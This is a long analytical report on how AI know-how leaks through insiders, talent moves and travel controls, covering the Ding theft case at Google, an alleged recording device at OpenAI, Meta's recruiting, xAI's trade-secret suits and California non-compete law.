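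Commentators disagree about how far Article 4 reaches. In *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), a defence of the rules in the state newspaper Global Times, a police-university professor stresses that there must be both a violation and a possible danger. He compares the rules with American powers to refuse a passport on security grounds. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who thinks officials can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily. The phrase "or other regulations" and the word "may" support Chong's view. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) are closer to the professor, and conclude that the authorities cannot stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer.

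If Song and Guan are right, the travel approvals that Bloomberg described have no basis in Article 4, because they are reportedly required based on people's work, not on any wrongdoing. The approvals would have to rest on older security law, unpublished instructions or pressure through employers. A researcher whose employer keeps their passport has no formal decision to appeal.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources also described the latest reported extension of the approvals, to family members. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, relays their account that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips, though this is not a blanket ban and may not cover every restricted person's family. A traveller whose family stays behind has a strong reason to come back.

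### Motive, opportunity and what the controls cost

Withdrawing Qian's clearance removed his opportunity to learn new American secrets and gave him a motive to leave. The China Initiative aimed to weaken the motive to steal through fear of prison, but it did little to limit what anyone could copy. For scientists who did not intend to steal, it mainly added a reason to leave. Most of those who left did so lawfully, and they took their know-how with them.

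A crackdown can therefore increase the total loss even if it deters thieves. Suppose, using invented figures, that it prevents one theft a year among 1,000 researchers but drives ten more of them to a rival country. It reduces the total loss only if the theft would have done more damage than losing ten experienced people to the rival. That may be true if the thief would have taken model weights, but it is much less likely if the thief would have taken a few documents about methods the ten already understand.

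China's travel controls limit the opportunities for recruitment. They make it harder for a foreign company to hire a researcher away, or for a foreign intelligence officer to meet one at a conference, as the Chinese officer Xu Yanjun did with American engineers. They don't stop someone from sending a file or talking to a recruiter online. This gap matters less for a company like DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its main models. It mostly has unpublished methods and the skill of its staff left to protect, and travel limits are better suited to those.

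Delaying a researcher's departure also protects specific methods better in AI than it did in Qian's rocketry. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a researcher held back for two years would leave with methods that need eight times as much computing power as the newest ones. The researcher's general skill would stay useful for longer, as Qian's did.

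The controls may also create motive. Someone who cannot take a holiday abroad without permission has a new grievance and still has full access to the company's secrets. Internet UA, a Ukrainian news site, relays Bloomberg's point that ambitious Chinese researchers may now have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. Those who leave early know fewer secrets, but China loses the work they would have done there. Officials called in the Manus founders after they had already moved to Singapore, and other emigrants may conclude that it is safer not to visit China.

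Collaboration also suffers, because researchers miss conferences and foreign partners cannot count on them to attend. Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, according to Nusca. The Australian Institute of International Affairs wants democracies to compete through research funding and an open culture. It would also accept narrower conditions on people whose training the public pays for, such as cooling-off periods or a duty to report later jobs. These would burden researchers far less than an exit ban, if they applied to everyone in a given post, whatever their nationality.

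Nobody outside the two governments can say whether any of these measures has reduced leaks. Neither government publishes counts of thefts from before and after, and deterred thefts leave no record. The Next Web cites an 89% drop since 2017 in the movement of AI talent to the United States, but this proves little about China's travel controls because nearly all of that period came before DeepSeek's staff handed in their passports.

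## Two criminal cases: documents taken from Google and a recorder at OpenAI

Two engineers from American AI companies came before the same federal judge in San Francisco in 2026. Linwei Ding received a sentence of about a year for stealing documents about the computers Google uses to train its models. A former OpenAI engineer denies hiding a recorder in a room where executives met, and his trial is due to start in January 2027. Neither man is accused of taking model weights.

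### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in May 2019. He worked on software to make machine learning run more efficiently on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use to train AI models, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). From about May 2022 to April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

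The documents described Google's Tensor Processing Unit (its own AI chip), its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. Ding worked on GPU software, so he could apparently read documents well outside his own work.

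A company with these documents would know a good deal about how to build and run a large training centre, but it would not have a model. It would also have to get the chips made, which American export controls make hard for a Chinese firm. The documents resemble Khan's centrifuge drawings in this respect.

Ding began copying when a young Chinese technology company was trying to hire him. By about June 2022 he was discussing becoming its chief technology officer. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) names the company as Rongshu. By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China, Zhisuan, and acting as its chief executive while still working for Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

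### How Google found out

The March 2024 indictment describes two discoveries almost four weeks apart. On 2 December 2023, Google detected that Ding, who was in China, had uploaded files to a second personal account. He told a company investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material in his possession, but did not mention the much larger collection in his first account.

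Ding then downloaded that collection to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. It cut off his access, searched his network activity and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him in March.

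Google therefore found the main theft about nineteen months after it began and eight months after the copying ended. Its monitoring caught a smaller upload in early December, but the company accepted Ding's explanation and his signature. If it had searched his history that week, it would probably have found the other files before he downloaded them. Jack Teixeira's superior likewise never checked that he had shredded his note.

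### Fourteen convictions, then seven

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). In February 2025 they brought a new indictment, which described seven categories of trade secrets and charged him with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. After an eleven-day trial, a jury took three hours to convict him on all fourteen counts (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*). An FBI official called the verdict of 29 January 2026 the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

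On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts and left the theft convictions in place. The same copying can be either crime under the Economic Espionage Act, depending mainly on whom the thief means to benefit.

| Crime | What prosecutors had to prove about his aims | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | He meant someone other than Google to benefit economically, and intended or knew that this would harm Google | He was founding a company and telling investors he would copy and modify Google's technology | Seven convictions stand |
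| Economic espionage | He intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents | He cited Chinese policy to investors, applied to a government talent programme and planned to work with two state-controlled bodies | Judge acquitted him on seven counts |

The evidence for theft was strong because Ding had a company and a plan to profit from the documents. The evidence for espionage depended on how one reads his dealings with the Chinese state. In his application to the talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai authorities, he wrote that he planned to "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" at an international level. A jury could take that as a statement of intent, but a founder would also write it to win a government grant, whatever his real aims. Founders in many countries tell investors that their product fits national policy.

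Timing also weakened the case. According to Business Today, the judge found that the evidence did not show Ding knew or intended that the government would benefit "during the relevant period". He finished the main copying in April 2023 and applied to the talent programme late that year. But he downloaded the files to his own computer in December, so timing may not explain the whole ruling.

According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria wrote that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft and was not enough to prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. A judge can overturn a guilty verdict for insufficient evidence only if no rational jury could have reached it. The ruling leaves open whether Ding wanted to help the Chinese government and whether his company would ever have done so.

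The distinction matters much more to a defendant, who faces a longer maximum sentence for espionage, than to Google, which lost the same documents either way. Espionage is also hard to prove against anyone who steals for a start-up in a country where the state subsidises the whole industry. The start-up may well end up serving the government, but prosecutors have to show that the thief intended this or knew it would happen.

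### The sentence, the sanctions and the appeal

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Business Today reports the same prison term but a $25,000 fine.

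The US Department of Justice reported much longer terms for two other recent insiders. Chenguang Gong got 46 months after pleading guilty to a single count of theft. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, on technology for detecting missile launches and helping fighter aircraft evade missiles. Peter Williams, an executive at an American defence contractor, got 87 months for selling parts of hacking tools to a Russian broker. Both men took military or intelligence technology, and Williams sold his to a hostile country's broker for a large profit, so the comparison does not show that Chhabria was unusually lenient. But a year in prison may not do much to deter an engineer who considers how valuable an AI start-up could be.

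On 19 October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to Ding: Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, two of MiraclePlus's funds, and a firm that one of the funds owns. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

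The State Department imposed the sanctions under a January 2023 law that covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The law applies even if no foreign state benefited, so the August acquittal did not prevent them. Sanctions are an executive decision, and no criminal court has found that MiraclePlus took part in the theft. Ding was by then appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, so his convictions on the remaining seven counts are not final.

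### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's counter-surveillance team found a recorder while sweeping an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the company's account in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, and the company estimated it had been there for two days. Its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

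Prosecutors allege that the recorder was hidden by an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to enter the room. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded him near it about six times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera inside. According to the FBI, that camera filmed him entering the room and looking behind the television on about 5 October. The complaint also alleges that he left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in another room. Prosecutors say that in late September he asked a chatbot about making and hiding recorders, and used a workplace tool to find out where executives met.

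The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. In a statement in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The company also said it had used its own AI models to study the device and identify who had planted it. The statement concerns files and covers only what OpenAI had found by mid-October. The recorder could have captured conversations in the room, where executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. Neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence that any recording got out.

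OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it was designed to evade detection. The FBI's photograph shows the name of Seeed Studio, a company that sells inexpensive parts to electronics hobbyists. A device made from such parts can still be sophisticated, because anyone with the skill can put strong encryption on a cheap circuit board. But the hardware alone does not suggest that a foreign intelligence service was involved.

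Forlini sees the visit of 5 October, five days after the discovery, as a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI says that before it fired the engineer, it restricted his access to parts of the office, cut off his network access and put him on leave. It worked with the FBI on the timing of his dismissal. If the restrictions were already in force on 5 October, they failed. If they came later, investigators may have left the room open, hoping the camera would catch whoever came back for the device.

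### A foreign connection that prosecutors have not charged

The engineer faces one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or theft of trade secrets. They do not need to prove whom he meant to benefit to convict him on the interception charge. The espionage case against Ding failed on that point.

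Officials nevertheless presented the arrest as a matter of national security. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American technology "from foreign threats". In a court filing, prosecutors wrote that the engineer was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. They also wrote that he was days away from flying there when the FBI arrested him, and that a Saudi military official had paid for his family's flight out of the country the next day.

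His lawyers offer ordinary explanations, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). They say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation and planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview in November. They also say the military official is a brother-in-law of the engineer's wife.

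The tickets are weak evidence either way, since a guilty person could also plan a trip in advance. The contact with the royal family member shows that the engineer had a possible future employer in Saudi Arabia, and considering a job offer is legal. According to prosecutors, he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. That suggests he was looking after his own finances more than working for a government.

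On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept the engineer in jail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear for trial, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports Tse's remark that, for the moment, the court was dealing with "no spy story".

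The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that the defendant was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not over (凤凰网, *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释*, 2026, summarising CNBC's coverage). The defendant must wear an ankle monitor and stay in northern California. Chhabria, who presided over Ding's trial, has set the trial for 20 January 2027. Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026) reports that at a hearing in November, Chhabria said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should.

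### Nineteen months and two days

| | Google | OpenAI (as alleged) |
|---|---|---|
| What the insider sought | Documents on chips and data centres | Conversations among executives |
| Who noticed | Google staff, after a later upload and news of his pitch to investors | OpenAI's counter-surveillance team, in a sweep |
| Time from first act to discovery | About 19 months | About two days |
| Did anything leave the company's control? | Yes, more than 2,000 pages | No evidence of it by mid-October |

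OpenAI's much faster discovery does not show that it is better at catching insiders, because a recorder is easier to find than uploads like Ding's. Only a few rooms in an office are worth hiding a recorder in, and a company can search them. Ding's uploads were hidden among the enormous number of files that Google's engineers move every day, and handling technical documents was part of his job.

Luck also affects how soon a sweep finds a recorder. Suppose a team sweeps a room every 30 days and never misses a device. If someone hides a recorder on a random day and removes it three days later, the team has a 3 in 30, or 10%, chance of finding it. With weekly sweeps, the chance rises to 3 in 7, or about 43%. These intervals are invented, but they show why one quick discovery is weak evidence of how many recorders a company would find.

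We can infer even less from the number of known cases about how many thefts there are. We would expect one proven theft if there had been one theft and companies caught every thief, but also if there had been fifty and they caught one in fifty. Companies may also quietly dismiss the employee or go to a civil court, as xAI did in its suits over departing staff, so not every theft that a company detects reaches a criminal court.

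Ding's case suggests that a more careful thief could go undetected for longer. The judge described him as disorganised, yet he kept the documents for more than a year and a half. Google looked through his history only after he had resigned and it had learned that he had appeared before investors in Beijing. A founder has to pitch to investors to raise money, but a government spy has no reason to do so, or even to resign. Would-be entrepreneurs may therefore be more likely than spies to be caught, which would also help explain why prosecutors struggle to prove espionage.

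Neither case involved model weights, so neither shows how well Google or OpenAI protects them. An employee who remembers what was said in a meeting would leave no upload or recorder to find. A company can search for copied files without waiting for a suspicious resignation. Google found Ding's uploads in records it already held, and it could run the same search on employees it has no reason to suspect.

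## Hiring between AI companies and dependence on small teams

Google could trace Ding's uploads because he copied files. Far more knowledge leaves AI companies with people who change jobs lawfully, and rivals openly bid to hire them. How much a company loses this way depends on how many people its models rely on and how quickly it can replace them.

### How many people a frontier model takes

Developers usually credit contributors in the paper that introduces a model or method.

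| Paper | Year | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| *Attention Is All You Need* (the transformer) | 2017 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 280 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | About 200, including 18 core contributors |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | More than 3,000 |

These lists show whom a company chose to credit, and companies differ in whom they include. Gemini 2.5 would presumably have succeeded without any one of its 3,000 contributors. DeepSeek's list of 18 is more informative, but those 18 also relied on the colleagues who had built the base model and kept the chips running.

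AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that core modelling teams stay small even as their companies grow. A company can add people who collect data or write tests, because they can work separately. But it cannot add more people to make the final decisions on a model's design and data, because every improvement has to fit into the same few large training runs each year. Some of Lambert's evidence comes from off-the-record talks with leaders at frontier companies, which outsiders cannot check.

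Lambert's own project, Tülu 3, is an openly documented recipe for turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. More than 20 authors worked on it from July to November 2024 and tested about 1,000 saved versions of their models. Lambert estimates that two to four engineers could now apply the same approach, because the hard part was finding out what worked. Frontier models are much larger projects, but repeating a method probably takes less work than inventing it there too.

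A reasonable guess is that a frontier model depends on dozens of people for its most important decisions and on hundreds for everything else. Lambert advises companies to avoid information silos, but concedes that some are inevitable when the best employees hold so much know-how.

Alignment teams have been smaller still. Six people at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the 2017 paper that introduced reinforcement learning from human preferences for modern AI systems. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, which used the technique to train models to follow instructions and led to ChatGPT, had 20 authors. Two had left OpenAI by the time it appeared, and others, including Jan Leike and John Schulman, later went to Anthropic. In 2025, the researcher Stephen McAleese counted about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety worldwide. The total depends heavily on what counts as safety work, but it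 is small enough that a few resignations can change what a company can do.

### What Meta offered and where people went

In 2025 Meta had plenty of chips, but its model Llama 4 was disappointing. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg then personally recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

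Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few leadership roles came with offers that large, and that not all of the money was paid on signing. The New York Times reported a package of about $250 million over four years for a 24-year-old researcher. The Wall Street Journal reported that a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines turned down an offer from Meta that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. In October, the co-founder joined Meta after all.

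Such offers show that Meta expected a great deal from a few people, but not that those people were irreplaceable. The company spent about $72 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. A researcher paid $62.5 million a year costs less than 0.1% of that, and earns back that pay by making the equipment very slightly more useful. Companies that have bought a lot of chips will therefore pay more for talent. Some of the new recruits left within weeks, including two who returned to OpenAI.

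Thinking Machines lost more of its founders a few months later. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, had started it in February 2025 with several former colleagues, and investors soon valued it at $12 billion. On 14 January 2026 she announced that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph, its own technology chief. About an hour later OpenAI announced that it had hired Zoph, his co-founder Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, an early member of the team. Investors had paid mostly for the start-up's people, so losing three at once hurt it much more than it would have hurt OpenAI.

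The best-known figures on staff movement come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks online career profiles. It reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its hires after two years and OpenAI 67%, and that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Venture firms publish such figures partly to attract founders, and profiles can be out of date. If the eight-to-one ratio compares numbers of moves, it also reflects the fact that OpenAI has more employees who could leave.

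Academic studies use similar data but cover a much wider group. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) identifies about 1.2 million AI workers by searching American job records for keywords, and links two firms if one hired at least one AI worker from the other within five years. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) finds that a firm's position in such a network helps predict its later market value, even after accounting for the size of its AI workforce. Hiring may bring in knowledge that raises a firm's value, or good people may choose firms that are about to do well. Neither study looks separately at the few hundred people who train frontier models.

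*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes that smaller group's network as "small and dense". It traces the intellectual lineage of nearly every important frontier model through OpenAI, which had hired much of its staff from Google Brain. This account is convincing for Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, but less convincing for Google's own models or DeepSeek's, whose makers learned much of what they knew from published papers or from each other.

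### November 2023: the staff overrule the board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board's members governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and they did not answer to investors. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day.

Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, announced on 20 November that it would hire Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to lead a new research group. By the end of that day, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on 21 November, the company announced that Altman would return under a new board, which included only one of the four directors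 who had removed him.

The board had acted within its legal powers, as a law firm hired by OpenAI concluded the following March, but it could not force employees to keep working there. A company can replace one of its 770 employees within months, but replacing 700 at once is much harder because the people who would interview and train the replacements are leaving too.

Threats to resign together usually fail because nobody wants to go first. An employee who resigns alone loses a salary and unvested shares, and changes nothing. The letter removed most of that risk, since each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign, and signing did not yet mean resigning. Microsoft said it had jobs for everyone. It already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, so the staff could expect to resume much of their work there. If Microsoft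 had lacked those rights and computers, the board would still have controlled something the staff badly needed.

Employees may have had motives for signing besides loyalty to Altman. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued it at around $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed along with the company. Some may have signed because their colleagues did. The board gave way without knowing how many would move to Microsoft, and the number remains unknown because nobody had to.

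The staff defended a chief executive that November, but the same leverage would work for other demands. Employees who thought a model was too dangerous to release, for example, could threaten to leave together. This would be harder if their employer's rivals and investors wanted the release, because no company would be offering them jobs and chips as Microsoft did.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

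Trade-secret law is easier to apply to one person than to a large group. Xuechen Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, he had access to components across the company's whole technology stack. A start-up that small can hardly keep its engineers' work separate, so one person can take nearly everything.

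xAI alleges that Li uploaded confidential files, including its entire source code, to a personal account on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. It also says he had sold about $7 million of company shares and later admitted in writing to taking files. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, accuses him of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data and fraud. Li denies wrongdoing.

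Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a temporary restraining order on 2 September. *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection. It also barred him from any generative-AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. Lin based the order on evidence of what Li had done, as the federal statute requires.

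FBI agents had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. He therefore risked incriminating himself by answering xAI's questions, and Lin allowed him to invoke his right to silence question by question. xAI's suit against him was still active in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

### Why the case against OpenAI failed

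In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had organised a series of departures from xAI to get its secrets. xAI pointed to eight engineers and executives who had left in quick succession that summer, nearly all for OpenAI. It alleged that Li and another engineer had taken source code while talking to the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. OpenAI replied that it had acquired no xAI secrets and that Li had never worked there, because it had withdrawn his job offer.

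Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her finding that "mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation". Even if the former employees had stolen files, xAI had not alleged facts suggesting that OpenAI encouraged the theft or that they used the files at OpenAI. Lin thought a looser standard would make companies liable whenever they hired someone who had improperly taken files from an earlier job.

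xAI's success against Li had weakened this second case. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by a law firm, points out that the restraining order kept Li out of OpenAI, which left xAI unable to argue that he had used its secrets there. For a company that wants to protect its secrets, this was still a good outcome. Stopping the files from reaching a rival is worth more than winning damages after they have arrived.

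Lin then refused xAI's request for a six-month pause to gather evidence and told the company it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). In March xAI filed a new version of its suit, which centred on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, a field Li understood, and that OpenAI wanted to know how xAI had built its Grok 4 model.

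On 15 June Lin dismissed this version for good. She found that asking candidates about past work is routine, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential (Stempel, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). xAI appealed in July and argued in its opening brief that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" (summarised in MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026). OpenAI asked for $1 million in legal fees and called the suit an act of bad faith (Daily Journal, *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit*, 2026).

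Lin's reasoning protects ordinary hiring but leaves a gap, because a candidate can let a short method slip in an interview. Even an interviewer who asks only general questions may learn which of a rival's ideas worked, without receiving any files. A company could even interview a rival's engineers and hire none of them. Employers can train their staff on what to leave out of a job talk, but few employers will find out what was said.

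### What California lets a company prevent

California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that keep people from a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the ban has also covered agreements that employees signed in other states. California courts also reject the inevitable-disclosure theory. Beck Reed Riden cites the 2002 case *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, in which the judges reasoned that the theory would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete.

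An engineer in San Francisco can resign on Friday and start at a rival on Monday, whereas Liang Mong-song had to wait out his agreement with TSMC. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some staff in Britain to paid non-competes of up to a year. That delay can set a researcher back considerably in such a fast-moving field, which gives people a reason to prefer a California employer.

Companies cannot solve the problem by agreeing not to hire each other's staff. The US Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies over such agreements in 2010, and they settled. Four of them later paid employees $415 million.

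An employer can still require confidentiality, demand its files back and search its own records when someone resigns. It can ask a judge to stop a former employee from using particular secrets, sue for damages, or go to the police. It can also offer shares that vest over several years, which probably keeps more people than the threat of a lawsuit.

The leading precedent, Waymo's suit against Uber, shows that downloaded files and a closely matching design are the kind of evidence that wins. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded about 14,000 files in December 2015, left the next month and founded a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought in 2016. Google's car business, by then called Waymo, sued in February 2017 after a supplier accidentally copied Waymo on an email about a circuit board for Uber's laser sensors. The board closely resembled Waymo's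 own.

The judge barred Levandowski from working on those sensors at Uber, finding that Uber knew or should have known that he had the files. Uber fired him when he would not cooperate with its inquiry. Uber settled during the trial in February 2018, giving Waymo about $245 million in Uber shares and promising not to use Waymo's secrets. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of theft and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

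Waymo had a drawing that connected the stolen files to Uber's product, and xAI had nothing comparable. Such evidence is harder to get in AI, because outsiders cannot see how a company trained its model. Beck Reed Riden suggests looking for implausibly fast progress. In a 2019 case between two self-driving companies, the court accepted that a start-up could not have developed its abilities independently in ten weeks. But speed alone proves less in AI, because companies regularly release surprising improvements within weeks of each other.

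### Can a company replace the people it loses?

AI companies can survive losing most of their founders. OpenAI announced eleven founders in 2015, and only three still worked there by the end of August 2024, but it has kept releasing models at or near the frontier. All eleven people who founded xAI with Musk had left by June 2026, according to The Next Web. Musk has said that xAI "was not built right first time around", so some of them may have left because of problems at the company.

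Even a departure that does the old employer little harm can give a rival years of experience. OpenAI went on to build GPT-4 after Anthropic's founders left, but the company they started became one of its strongest competitors.

Several teams also reach similar results. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Microsoft AI (2026) trained a reasoning model from scratch, without using other companies' models as teachers, and describes it as competitive with models of similar size in science and coding. But Microsoft had hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that trained its own models, in 2024, so rivals may catch up because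 people move between companies.

Compute is scarce too. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They explained each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning by its training compute, release date, developer, and a remainder specific to the model. They estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. For the best models, compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance.

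That leaves a modest share for skill, but the method may understate it. A company gets the benefit of its compute only if its engineers know how to use thousands of chips at once. Comparing the leading companies also misses any skill they all share. Microsoft appears 60 times as efficient as small developers and DeepSeek only 2.3 times, but this is weak evidence about the talent of their staff, because training a small model on a larger one's outputs also raises efficiency. Even models from the same developer differ widely. After adjusting for date and compute, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between strong and weak models, so the decisions of particular teams could still matter a lot.

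Epoch AI doubts that hiring and copying can make up for a rival's tenfold advantage in compute. People move in both directions, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If know-how from other companies were enough, they could skip most of those experiments. The best evidence therefore suggests that a few experienced people help most when their new employer already has enough chips, as Meta did in 2025.

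AI now writes most of the code at leading companies and does part of the research. This makes a departing programmer easier to replace, but it helps less in replacing the person who decides which experiments to run and whether to believe the results. A small team directing many AI agents could also have more influence over a model than a large team had before.

A company's exposure also depends on how many people share each skill. Suppose it relies on 30 separate skills, and each person leaves in a given year with probability 15%, roughly the middle of the range that SignalFire's retention figures imply. If k people hold each skill and leave independently, the chance of losing at least one skill completely within a year is

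1 − (1 − 0.15^k)^30

That chance is about 99% with one holder per skill, about 49% with two, and about 10% with three. Group departures, like the one from Thinking Machines, would raise the last two figures.

Compartmentation makes a company's secrets safer, because fewer people can leak them, but it also makes staff harder to replace. This conflict hardly arises for model weights, since a company can keep spare copies without letting more people read them. Backing up know-how, however, means teaching it to more people, each of whom could leak it.

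### Is it a loss when alignment know-how spreads?

Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024, as OpenAI was dissolving his Superalignment team. OpenAI lost his judgement to Anthropic, but the public was worse off only if OpenAI stopped work that nobody resumed elsewhere. The public may have benefited if Leike had more time and computing power for the work at Anthropic.

A company that wants dangerous failures to be rare everywhere has good reason to let such knowledge spread, because a rival's badly controlled model can harm people who never chose to use it. OpenAI and DeepMind published the 2017 method, and developers around the world have used it to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

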